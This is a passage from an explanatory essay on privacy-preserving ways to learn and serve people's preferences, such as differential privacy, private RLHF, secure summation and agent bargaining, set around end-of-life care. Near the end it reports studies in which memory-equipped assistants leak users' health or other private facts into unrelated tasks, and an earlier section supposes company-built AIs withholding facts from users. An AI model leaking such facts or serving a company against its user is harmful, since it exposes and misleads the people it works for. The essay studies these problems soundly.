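Randomised response did best, slightly better than no protection, but it changes almost no labels at these privacy budgets. With four possible answers, it changes a label with probability 3 / (e^ε + 3). At ε = 9, the expected number of changes among the 1,500 training labels is about 0.6. At ε = 16, the chance that any label changes is about 1 in 2,000, so the model almost certainly trained on the original data. The slight improvement over the baseline probably reflects chance in a single training run.

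A second experiment gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost when answers are protected. The researchers trained a model to match the spread of opinion in different countries and scored the match from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.686 before training to 0.843 after training without protection. With randomised response, it reached 0.748 at ε = 1, about 39% of that improvement. At ε = 5 it reached 0.836, or about 96%, but this weaker protection lets an observer's odds about a person's answer change by a factor of up to 148.

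In the main experiment, the guarantee protects the group's label for a question, not a respondent's answers. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that protecting all of a respondent's answers multiplies the privacy budget, ε, by the number of records involved. The training set holds about 75 of the questions, so at ε = 9 the total is about 675. Since the method draws fresh noise for each rewording of a question, the total could reach 13,500, and a budget that large offers no formal protection.

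In practice, respondents are probably safer than these numbers suggest, because one person rarely changes the median of a large group. But that protection comes from taking the median, so they would have it even without any noise.

### Training on private preferences

Jiang and colleagues have made more progress with pairwise comparisons. They noticed that reversing a rater's choice would change the resulting model update only along one line, which anyone can work out from the text of the two answers. They therefore need to add noise only along that line, not across all of the model's billions of parameters.

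At ε = 1, the method pushes the model towards the rater's preferred answer 73% of the time, somewhat harder than usual, and pushes it the other way 27% of the time. The pushes are sized so that their average is correct. An observer can't be sure which answer a rater preferred, but the errors largely cancel out across many raters.

The researchers used a public dataset with about 161,000 comparisons to test how often the trained models favoured the answer that people had preferred. Guessing would score 50%. The last row below comes from *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026), which used a smaller model and 32,000 training comparisons from the same dataset.

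| Method | What it protects | ε | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | None | 64.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | The choice between two answers | 1 | 63.6% |
| Randomised response | The choice between two answers | 1 | 60.3% |
| Noisy training of the chatbot | The choice and the text | 16 | 55% |
| Cho and Sun's private reward model | The choice and the text | 1 | 59.4% |

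So a method can protect people's choices with little loss of accuracy. The protection also reduced membership inference. After ordinary training, an attacker's success at guessing preferences improved by 7 to 10 percentage points more on the training comparisons than on new ones. With Jiang and colleagues' method at ε = 0.5, the gap was below 1 point.

Whether the question and the two answers need protection depends on who wrote them. Jiang and colleagues assume that everyone may see all three, which is reasonable if a company wrote them. If a patient typed the question and mentioned her diagnosis, protecting only her choice of answer would leave the most sensitive part exposed.

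Cho and Sun protect the whole record, but they add noise only while training the reward model. An ordinary chatbot then writes several replies and the reward model picks one, so the noise can't damage the chatbot's writing. They also show that each time the number of records doubles, the loss from limited data halves and the extra loss from privacy falls to a quarter, so privacy accounts for a smaller share of the loss as the population grows.

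Both methods protect one record at a time. In one of Eldagla and colleagues' datasets, the median user made 225 comparisons, so at ε = 1 per comparison, that user's worst-case total privacy budget is ε = 225. Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's records together to future work.

### Adding up answers that nobody sees

A trusted collector gives much better results than randomised response, but residents may have good reasons not to trust one. Secure summation lets a server learn a total without seeing the numbers that go into it. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate comfort 1 point above longer life, and Clara rates it 4 points below. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

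| Person | True rating | Ana and Ben's number (37) | Ana and Clara's number (12) | Ben and Clara's number (50) | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +37 | +12 | | 50 |
| Ben | +1 | −37 | | +50 | 14 |
| Clara | −4 | | −12 | −50 | −66 |
| **Total** | **−2** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **−2** |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct total of −2. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that each number the server receives looks completely random.) The region could also use this method to average people's weights without collecting them.

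However, the total is exact, and exact totals allow reconstruction. If the region repeats the sum the next day without Clara, subtracting the new total from the old one gives her rating. Ana and Ben could also work out her rating by sharing their own once they know the total. And because the server can't see individual ratings, it can't easily tell if someone has entered −400.

Noise solves the first two problems if there are enough people. Each resident can add a small random amount to their rating before masking it, so that together these amounts match the noise a trusted collector would have added. The region then gets nearly the same accuracy without anyone else learning residents' true answers. The fourth premise, that collecting information about individuals is intrusive, is therefore much weaker when the region only wants one default, although people still have to answer a question.

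In federated training, each person's device trains a copy of the model on that person's answers and sends back only the changes, which a server averages. The answers stay on the device, but the changes depend on them. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker could sometimes recover training images and text from such changes. Secure summation can hide each person's changes within the average, which works well for a general model.

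Hiding people's differences is harder when the system has to learn them. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated method for people with conflicting preferences. Each device computes a short list of numbers that summarises its owner's preferences. The server collects these summaries, sorts people into groups of similar size and tells each device its group. Devices also use other people's summaries to improve their own estimates.

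The raw answers never leave the device, but the server needs each person's summary separately to sort people into groups, so basic secure summation can't hide the summaries. In the hospital region, a summary might be the weights that show how a patient wants to die, and one of the groups might consist of people who believe that only God may end a life.

### What a group's answers reveal about its members

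Suppose the region publishes, with strong differential privacy, that 80% of the members of a local church want doctors to prolong life. Anyone who knows that a woman belongs to the church can now put the chance that she wants this at 80% instead of 30%, even if she never took part in the survey. They have learned more about her than the nurse learned from a patient's own randomised answer, which raised the chance only to 56%.

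This is population inference, and differential privacy doesn't prevent it. The guarantee only limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. The church's figure would have been about 80% whatever this woman said, so the region has kept its promise to her.

Defenders of differential privacy think it should work this way. The discovery that smoking causes lung cancer revealed something about every smoker, including those who had never taken part in a study. A rule against such inferences would prevent anyone from learning anything useful about a population, and would prevent the region from setting a sensible default.

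But the woman may still object if a doctor withholds a comfort-first option because of her church, even though the statistic contains nothing she said. Her complaint would be about how the doctor used the statistic, so adding more noise to the survey wouldn't address it. The EU court's broad reading of Article 9 might, since the hospital would be processing information about a named patient's religion. Even then, the law would restrict only what the hospital may do with the statistic, which would remain public.

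The church might also have its own interest in privacy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued that groups can have a right to privacy that isn't just the sum of their members' rights. When Qi and colleagues trained a language model on the average answers of different regions, an attacker with access to the model could often tell which region a set of answers came from. Noise that protects individual respondents won't necessarily prevent this, because the regional pattern is what the developers wanted the model to learn.

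### The cost of noise to minorities

The noise needed to hide one person is the same size whether the group has 10,000 members or 20, so it distorts the results of small groups most. With a budget of ln 3 per person, and the same 30% holding the view in every group, the standard errors are:

| Size of group | Randomised response, one question | Trusted collector, one question | Trusted collector, 50 questions |
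|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.01 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 1.3 points | 64 points |
| 20 | 22 points | 6 points | Over 300 points |

An error of 10 points could lead the region to believe that a congregation of 100 is evenly split when 60 of its members want their lives prolonged. If a large group asks 50 questions, the noise barely affects its results, but a group of 20 would learn nothing from its results.

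The same thing happens when developers train models with noise. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data, and often for groups on which the model was already less accurate. The usual training method first limits how much any one example can change the model, then adds noise. Unusual examples would otherwise tend to change the model most, so the limit removes more of what it could have learned from them.

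This is a serious problem for a value model, because Kang's results suggest that it can learn a great deal from a single unusual person. Strong differential privacy prevents any one person from having that much influence, so the system has to wait until enough similar people have answered. The region could offer small groups weaker protection in return for more accurate results, but members of these groups are often the easiest to identify and may have the most to fear from exposure.

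A default for 10,000 people can be good even if one patient's answers hardly affect it. Advice about her own treatment has to depend on her answers, so no amount of noise gives a good compromise between hiding them and giving her useful advice. A system that gives such advice must be able to use her answers without noise hiding them.

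## Can a system serve individuals without a central file on each of them?

If every patient in the hospital region gets the treatment she prefers, anyone who sees who got which treatment also learns the patients' preferences. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, point out that ordinary differential privacy therefore makes it impossible to serve individuals well. With a privacy budget of ln 3, a patient who wants comfort-first care can be at most three times as likely to get it as if she wanted the opposite. The region then can't give both kinds of patient the right treatment more than 75% of the time. With a budget of 0.1, it could do little better than chance.

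### Hiding a person from everyone else

A weaker guarantee, joint differential privacy, lets a person's data affect her own outcome as much as necessary but limits its effect on what everyone else receives. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced it. For every person i, it requires:

P(M(D)₋ᵢ is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′)₋ᵢ is in O)

D and D′ differ only in person i's data, and M(D)₋ᵢ is the list of what everybody except i receives. If the system advises this woman and 9,999 other residents, the others could compare all the advice they got and still learn little about what she told it.

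Kearns and colleagues wanted a recommendation service that people would have no reason to avoid. Suppose an app sends a whole town to either the beach or the mountains, whichever more people prefer. If the numbers are close, one person could change where everyone else goes by refusing to take part. Joint differential privacy limits how much any one person can influence the advice others get. Kearns and colleagues proved that with this limit, in large groups, where no one person's actions matter much to anyone else, nobody can gain much by staying out or ignoring the advice. They assume that people who take part tell the truth.

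The guarantee doesn't stop whoever runs the system from seeing the data, and it protects a person only as long as their outcome stays hidden. For example, a nurse who sees a patient on a ventilator can guess what the patient asked for.

### Public facts and a private device

Hsu and colleagues prefer a design they compare to a billboard. The system publishes a differentially private result to everyone, and each person combines it with their own data. This always satisfies joint differential privacy, because a change in one person's data can affect what others receive only through the published result, which it barely changes.

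The region's default fits this design well. The region publishes a noisy count of residents' preferences and makes comfort-first care the default. Only patients who disagree need to record their choice, on their phone or on a card in their wallet, and doctors read it only if the patient can't speak. If 60% of population B's minority do so, average welfare is 0.28, the same as with a signed form, but the region has no list of these patients.

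Besides a default, the region could publish on the billboard how each treatment rates on comfort, length of life and time with family, and a patient's phone could multiply these ratings by her own weights. The grandmother described earlier would still get 0.58 for comfort-first care and 0.46 for prolonging life, but nobody else would know that she puts a weight of 0.4 on having her family near. *Coordination Complexity* (2015) studies how short such a public message can be. It shows that if a short message is enough to coordinate a population, and no single person has much effect on the total, a good method with joint differential privacy also exists.

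However, a phone that holds her weights still holds a file on her. A thief, a relative or a court might get into it. Someone else must also be able to open it when she is unconscious, and if the ambulance crew can't find it, she gets the default. A central register would solve that problem but recreate the list the region was trying to avoid.

### When there aren't enough places

One patient's choice of treatment doesn't usually limit another's, but her choice of hospice bed can. Hsu and colleagues assign scarce places with a simulated auction, which works as follows:

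1. Each kind of bed starts at a price of 0. The program bids for each patient on the kind whose value to her exceeds its price by the most.
2. A noisy counter tracks the bids for each kind of bed. The price goes up a step whenever the count grows by roughly the number of beds available.
3. A patient loses her provisional place once enough later bids arrive, and the program then bids for her again.
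4. The auction stops when few patients are still bidding. The program publishes the history of prices, from which each patient's device can work out which bed she got.

Nobody pays these prices, which are used only to sort people. Stopping early limits how many bids any patient can make, so less noise is needed to hide those bids. But the operator must still know how much every patient values every kind of bed, so the method protects patients from each other but not from the operator.

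The method also needs many identical beds. Hsu and colleagues proved that no jointly private method can come close to the best assignment when there are only a few beds of each kind. For 10,000 patients, two kinds of bed, ε = 1 and an average loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their own guarantee requires more than 40 billion beds of each kind for a 95% chance of success. The number actually needed is probably far lower, but the guarantee as it stands is useless for a region of this size. Suitable prices may also not exist if patients need combinations, such as a hospital bed at home and a night nurse.

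### Learning how people disagree without knowing who they are

Before the billboard can show how treatments rate on comfort or family, someone has to discover that these are the things people disagree about. Earlier methods needed linked data for this. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can work without it.

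Raters compare two recordings of a robot or a simulated vehicle, and the data doesn't show which comparisons came from the same rater. A model summarises each recording as a list of numbers, then subtracts the rejected recording's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. A new user answers some comparisons, and each direction is weighted by how well it predicts her answers. For example, if there were only two directions, and they assigned typical probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the answers she gave, their weights would be two-thirds and one-third.

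Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that knows which answers came from the same rater. The last three columns show how often each model predicted a new user's remaining choices:

| Task | Training comparisons | Questions for the new user | One model for everyone | Anonymous method | Method with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway | 300 | 30 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
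| Reaching for one of four targets | 600 | 60 | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Moving a humanoid body | 1,000 | 250 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot, two jobs | 100 | 15 | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Kitchen robot, three jobs | 900 | 90 | 53.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen robot, four jobs | 2,400 | 180 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

The anonymous method predicted choices better than a general model on every task, though only slightly better on the humanoid task. It also worked for users whose goals were missing from the training data. After 30 questions, it predicted 78% of these users' choices in the driving task and 94% in the reaching task.

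Predicting choices accurately didn't always produce the right behaviour. Kalra and colleagues trained the kitchen robot on the learned scores. With two possible jobs, the robot did the one the user wanted 83% of the time when the scores came from the version with identities, and 33% when they came from the anonymous version. With four jobs, the hardest task, those rates fell to 66% and 5%, although leaving out identities had lowered prediction accuracy by only about six points.

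These results are consistent with the proofs that anonymous comparisons can't show how options rank by average score. The method couldn't tell populations A and B apart either, but it doesn't need to, because it never estimates an average. It finds the ways options differ, then uses the new user's own linked answers to work out what she wants.

The raters' opinions may affect the first step less than one would expect. If a rater had picked the other recording, the difference between the two would only change sign, and signs affect the directions only through the average of all the differences. The directions therefore mostly reflect how the recordings vary. This helps explain why the method can work without the raters' identities, but it also means the method could miss something people care about if the recordings hardly differ on it.

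The method also assumes that the numerical summaries capture what matters to people and that each person's score is roughly a weighted sum of the directions. In the main tests, each user cared about a single objective, such as opening the microwave, and none of the tests involved a moral question. A patient's view of ventilators may depend on her faith, which no summary of the treatments would contain. Few people would also answer 180 questions about their own death. If she did, her answers could in principle stay on her phone, much as in federated training, and the phone could download only the shared directions.

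### Agents that bargain for their owners

A more ambitious proposal would give everyone an AI agent that knows their values and negotiates for them. Seb Krier's September 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* presents this as an alternative to central planning. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.) The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Krier thinks AI agents could make it very cheap.

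One of his examples is a family whose child has asthma. Their agent sets a high price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a delivery company's agent either pays it or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to let her through.

Krier wants people to have complete privacy and control over the profile their agent builds. He suggests protecting it with differential privacy and with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the facts behind it. He admits that it is hard to design an agent aligned with its user and to show that it is aligned. In *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, Sosebee (2026) agrees that aligning AI with one person's values remains largely unsolved.

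Even a perfectly loyal agent reveals something about the person it represents whenever it makes an offer. If one house on the street charges diesel lorries ten times the usual rate, the delivery company can guess that somebody there has bad lungs. Cryptography can hide the reasons for a price, but the other side still has to see the price.

Pooling offers would help. In another of Krier's examples, each homeowner privately enters the lowest amount they would accept from a developer, and software combines these into one offer, so the developer sees a single number.

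His example of health insurance is more worrying. The insurer's agent looks at a customer's eating habits and offers a discount if the customer lets their own agent discourage sugary purchases. The customer can refuse, but if most people with healthy diets accept, the insurer can take a refusal as a sign of an unhealthy diet.

### What prices reveal, and whose wishes they count

As Hayek argued, prices can coordinate people without a planner that knows what everyone wants. They don't require clever agents either. A hospice that posts a price for a private room doesn't need a model of anyone's values. It learns who takes the room and that the room was worth at least that much to them, but not why they wanted it.

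A long record of purchases reveals much more, especially if one company holds all of it. Some payment schemes try to limit disclosure. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) design transfers for problems like pollution that reach an efficient outcome without anyone disclosing private information, such as their beliefs or costs. Each payment depends on a publicly observable total and on how far a participant's action is from the market average, so someone still has to measure what each participant did.

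Prices also give more weight to people with more money. Suppose two patients want the last private room. It would add 0.2 to a rich patient's welfare and 0.8 to a poor patient's, but the rich patient would pay €20,000 for it and the poor one can't raise more than €3,000. An auction would give the room to the rich patient, who would benefit less. Krier acknowledges this problem, pointing out that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs cash, and that the outcome depends on who holds the right initially. He would use equal votes for some community decisions and give everyone vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power for their agents.

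Vouchers for an agent wouldn't help the poor patient outbid the rich one, because she would have a better negotiator but no more money. The region could instead give each patient 100 points to spend on all their care. If the poor patient spends 80 points on the room and the rich patient spends 20, the poor one gets it. But the points don't measure who would benefit more, and neither does the limited influence that Bostrom suggested for extrapolated volition.

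The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Coasean Compression* argues that markets at scale fail to account for values that are hard to write into contracts, such as friendship and belonging. A dying patient's agent could bargain for more hours of nursing, but it couldn't buy the company of a daughter who comes because she wants to.

### Asking only what changes the outcome

*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) offers a test for whether a procedure collects too much information. A procedure is contextually private if it distinguishes between two answers a person could give only when those answers would lead to different outcomes, with everyone else's answers held fixed.

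Many common procedures collect more information than they need. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, but the auctioneer learns exactly what every loser would have paid. A lawsuit by Texas and other US states alleged that Google used advertisers' past bids in such auctions to set personal minimum prices for them later. A descending auction avoids collecting this extra information. The price falls until someone accepts it, so the other bidders never reveal exactly what they would have paid.

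The test is surprisingly strict. Suppose a hospice has a garden room and a quiet room for two patients, and wants to give each the room they prefer where possible. If both want the garden room, the first patient gets it, and if both want the quiet room, the second does.

The hospice asks the first patient, who wants the quiet room. It then has to ask the second, who also wants the quiet room and gets it. The first patient has revealed her preference needlessly, because given the second patient's answer, she would have got the garden room whatever she said. Asking in the other order causes the same problem for the second patient. The hospice can avoid this by letting one patient choose and giving the other whatever is left, but then the other patient's wishes never count.

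Haupt and Hitzig found that procedures do better if they can count how many people have some property without identifying them. With such counts, the second-price auction also passes.

The region can apply the same test to its default. A vote between comfort and longer life fails if officials read every ballot, because one ballot hardly ever changes the result. It passes if they learn only whether more than half of residents prefer comfort. Asking a patient which treatment she wants for herself also passes, since her answer determines her treatment. A questionnaire that measures 19 values generally fails, because many different profiles lead to the same treatment.

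The test involves no noise, and a procedure can pass it while collecting everything about a person, if the outcome depends on all of that information, so it doesn't replace differential privacy. But it is easy to check, since people can remember what they were asked. Cryptography can hide much more, but people have to trust it. Haupt and Hitzig cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that their messages were end-to-end encrypted.

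### When companies compete for users

The proposals so far assume the system is trying to serve its users, but a company that sells AI advice may have other aims. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition would make such companies serve a diverse population anyway. They compare companies that can offer each user a different model with companies that must offer everyone the same one.

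In one mathematical model, each company commits in advance to how its AI will converse, and each user picks the company whose AI helps her most. The companies care what users do. For example, a drug manufacturer wants doctors to prescribe its products.

With personalised models, a user does about as well as she would with a fully aligned AI that had only the information all the companies share. This holds whenever the companies' strategies are stable and their interests meet a fairly mild condition. Each company's interests must divide into separate parts, one for each user, and some weighted mix of the companies' interests in a user must roughly match her own. For example, suppose one company profits from comfort care and another from intensive care, and a patient cares about both comfort and length of life. A mix of the two companies' interests might match hers even though neither company's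 does alone.

The same condition isn't enough for anonymous models. A company that has to tell everyone the same thing may withhold a fact because some users would act on it in a way the company dislikes, and then nobody learns it. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which users get almost nothing useful from any of the models. Anonymous models will serve users well if a stricter condition holds, that some companies' interests are themselves mixes of the users' interests, along with some further assumptions. A new user with unusual preferences can also ruin an anonymous market for everyone else, which can't happen in a personalised market.

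Collina and colleagues tested how realistic the conditions are using opinion survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The milder condition held approximately, and more closely with more companies. Errors for the stricter condition were about 40% larger.

This is an argument for letting companies know who their users are, but the model leaves out most of what users might lose. In the model, companies can't sell profiles or have them stolen, and users always find the best company for them. Anonymity fails in this model because, although a user can still tell the AI about herself, a company can't treat her differently from anyone else who says the same things.

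### What assistants with memory give away

Companies already sell assistants that remember their users. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that such assistants usually extract facts from past conversations and load a fixed set of them at the start of each new conversation. A fact that a user mentioned while asking about her health is then available when she asks for help with a letter to her landlord.

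In 2025, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues built a test of this called CIMemories, based on Nissenbaum's idea that information should follow the norms of its setting. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the test gives a model an invented person's profile with more than 100 facts about matters such as health, money and relationships. It then sets tasks such as applying for a bank loan, and checks whether the model includes facts that don't belong, such as medical history. Mireshghallah and colleagues reported violation rates of up to 69% for leading models.

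Leaks add up as people use an assistant for more things. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small open model and found that, after 48 tasks, it had leaked about 26% of the protected facts at least once. Special training kept the share below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it worse at judging which facts belong in a task.

An assistant can also reveal a fact without mentioning it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 facts from a person's profile along with an unrelated task. They then tested whether an attacker could tell from the answer if a particular fact, such as a pregnancy, had been among the 15. For some facts that the answer never discussed, the attacker did better than chance. Checking answers for private words wouldn't catch this.

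Joint differential privacy doesn't cover these leaks, because it limits what the system reveals about a woman through its outputs to other people, not what her own assistant reveals when it writes to them for her. Her phone could keep her views on dying from the region, and a letter her assistant writes to her landlord could still hint at them.

The safest remedy is to load only the facts a task needs, much as Poole and Jahanbakhsh passed on only the relevant values. But facts can lose their meaning when software separates them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the example of a stored note that "she" began weekly therapy. Earlier notes show that "she" is the user's girlfriend, who may never have used the assistant. An assistant that loads the note alone could attribute the therapy to the wrong person.
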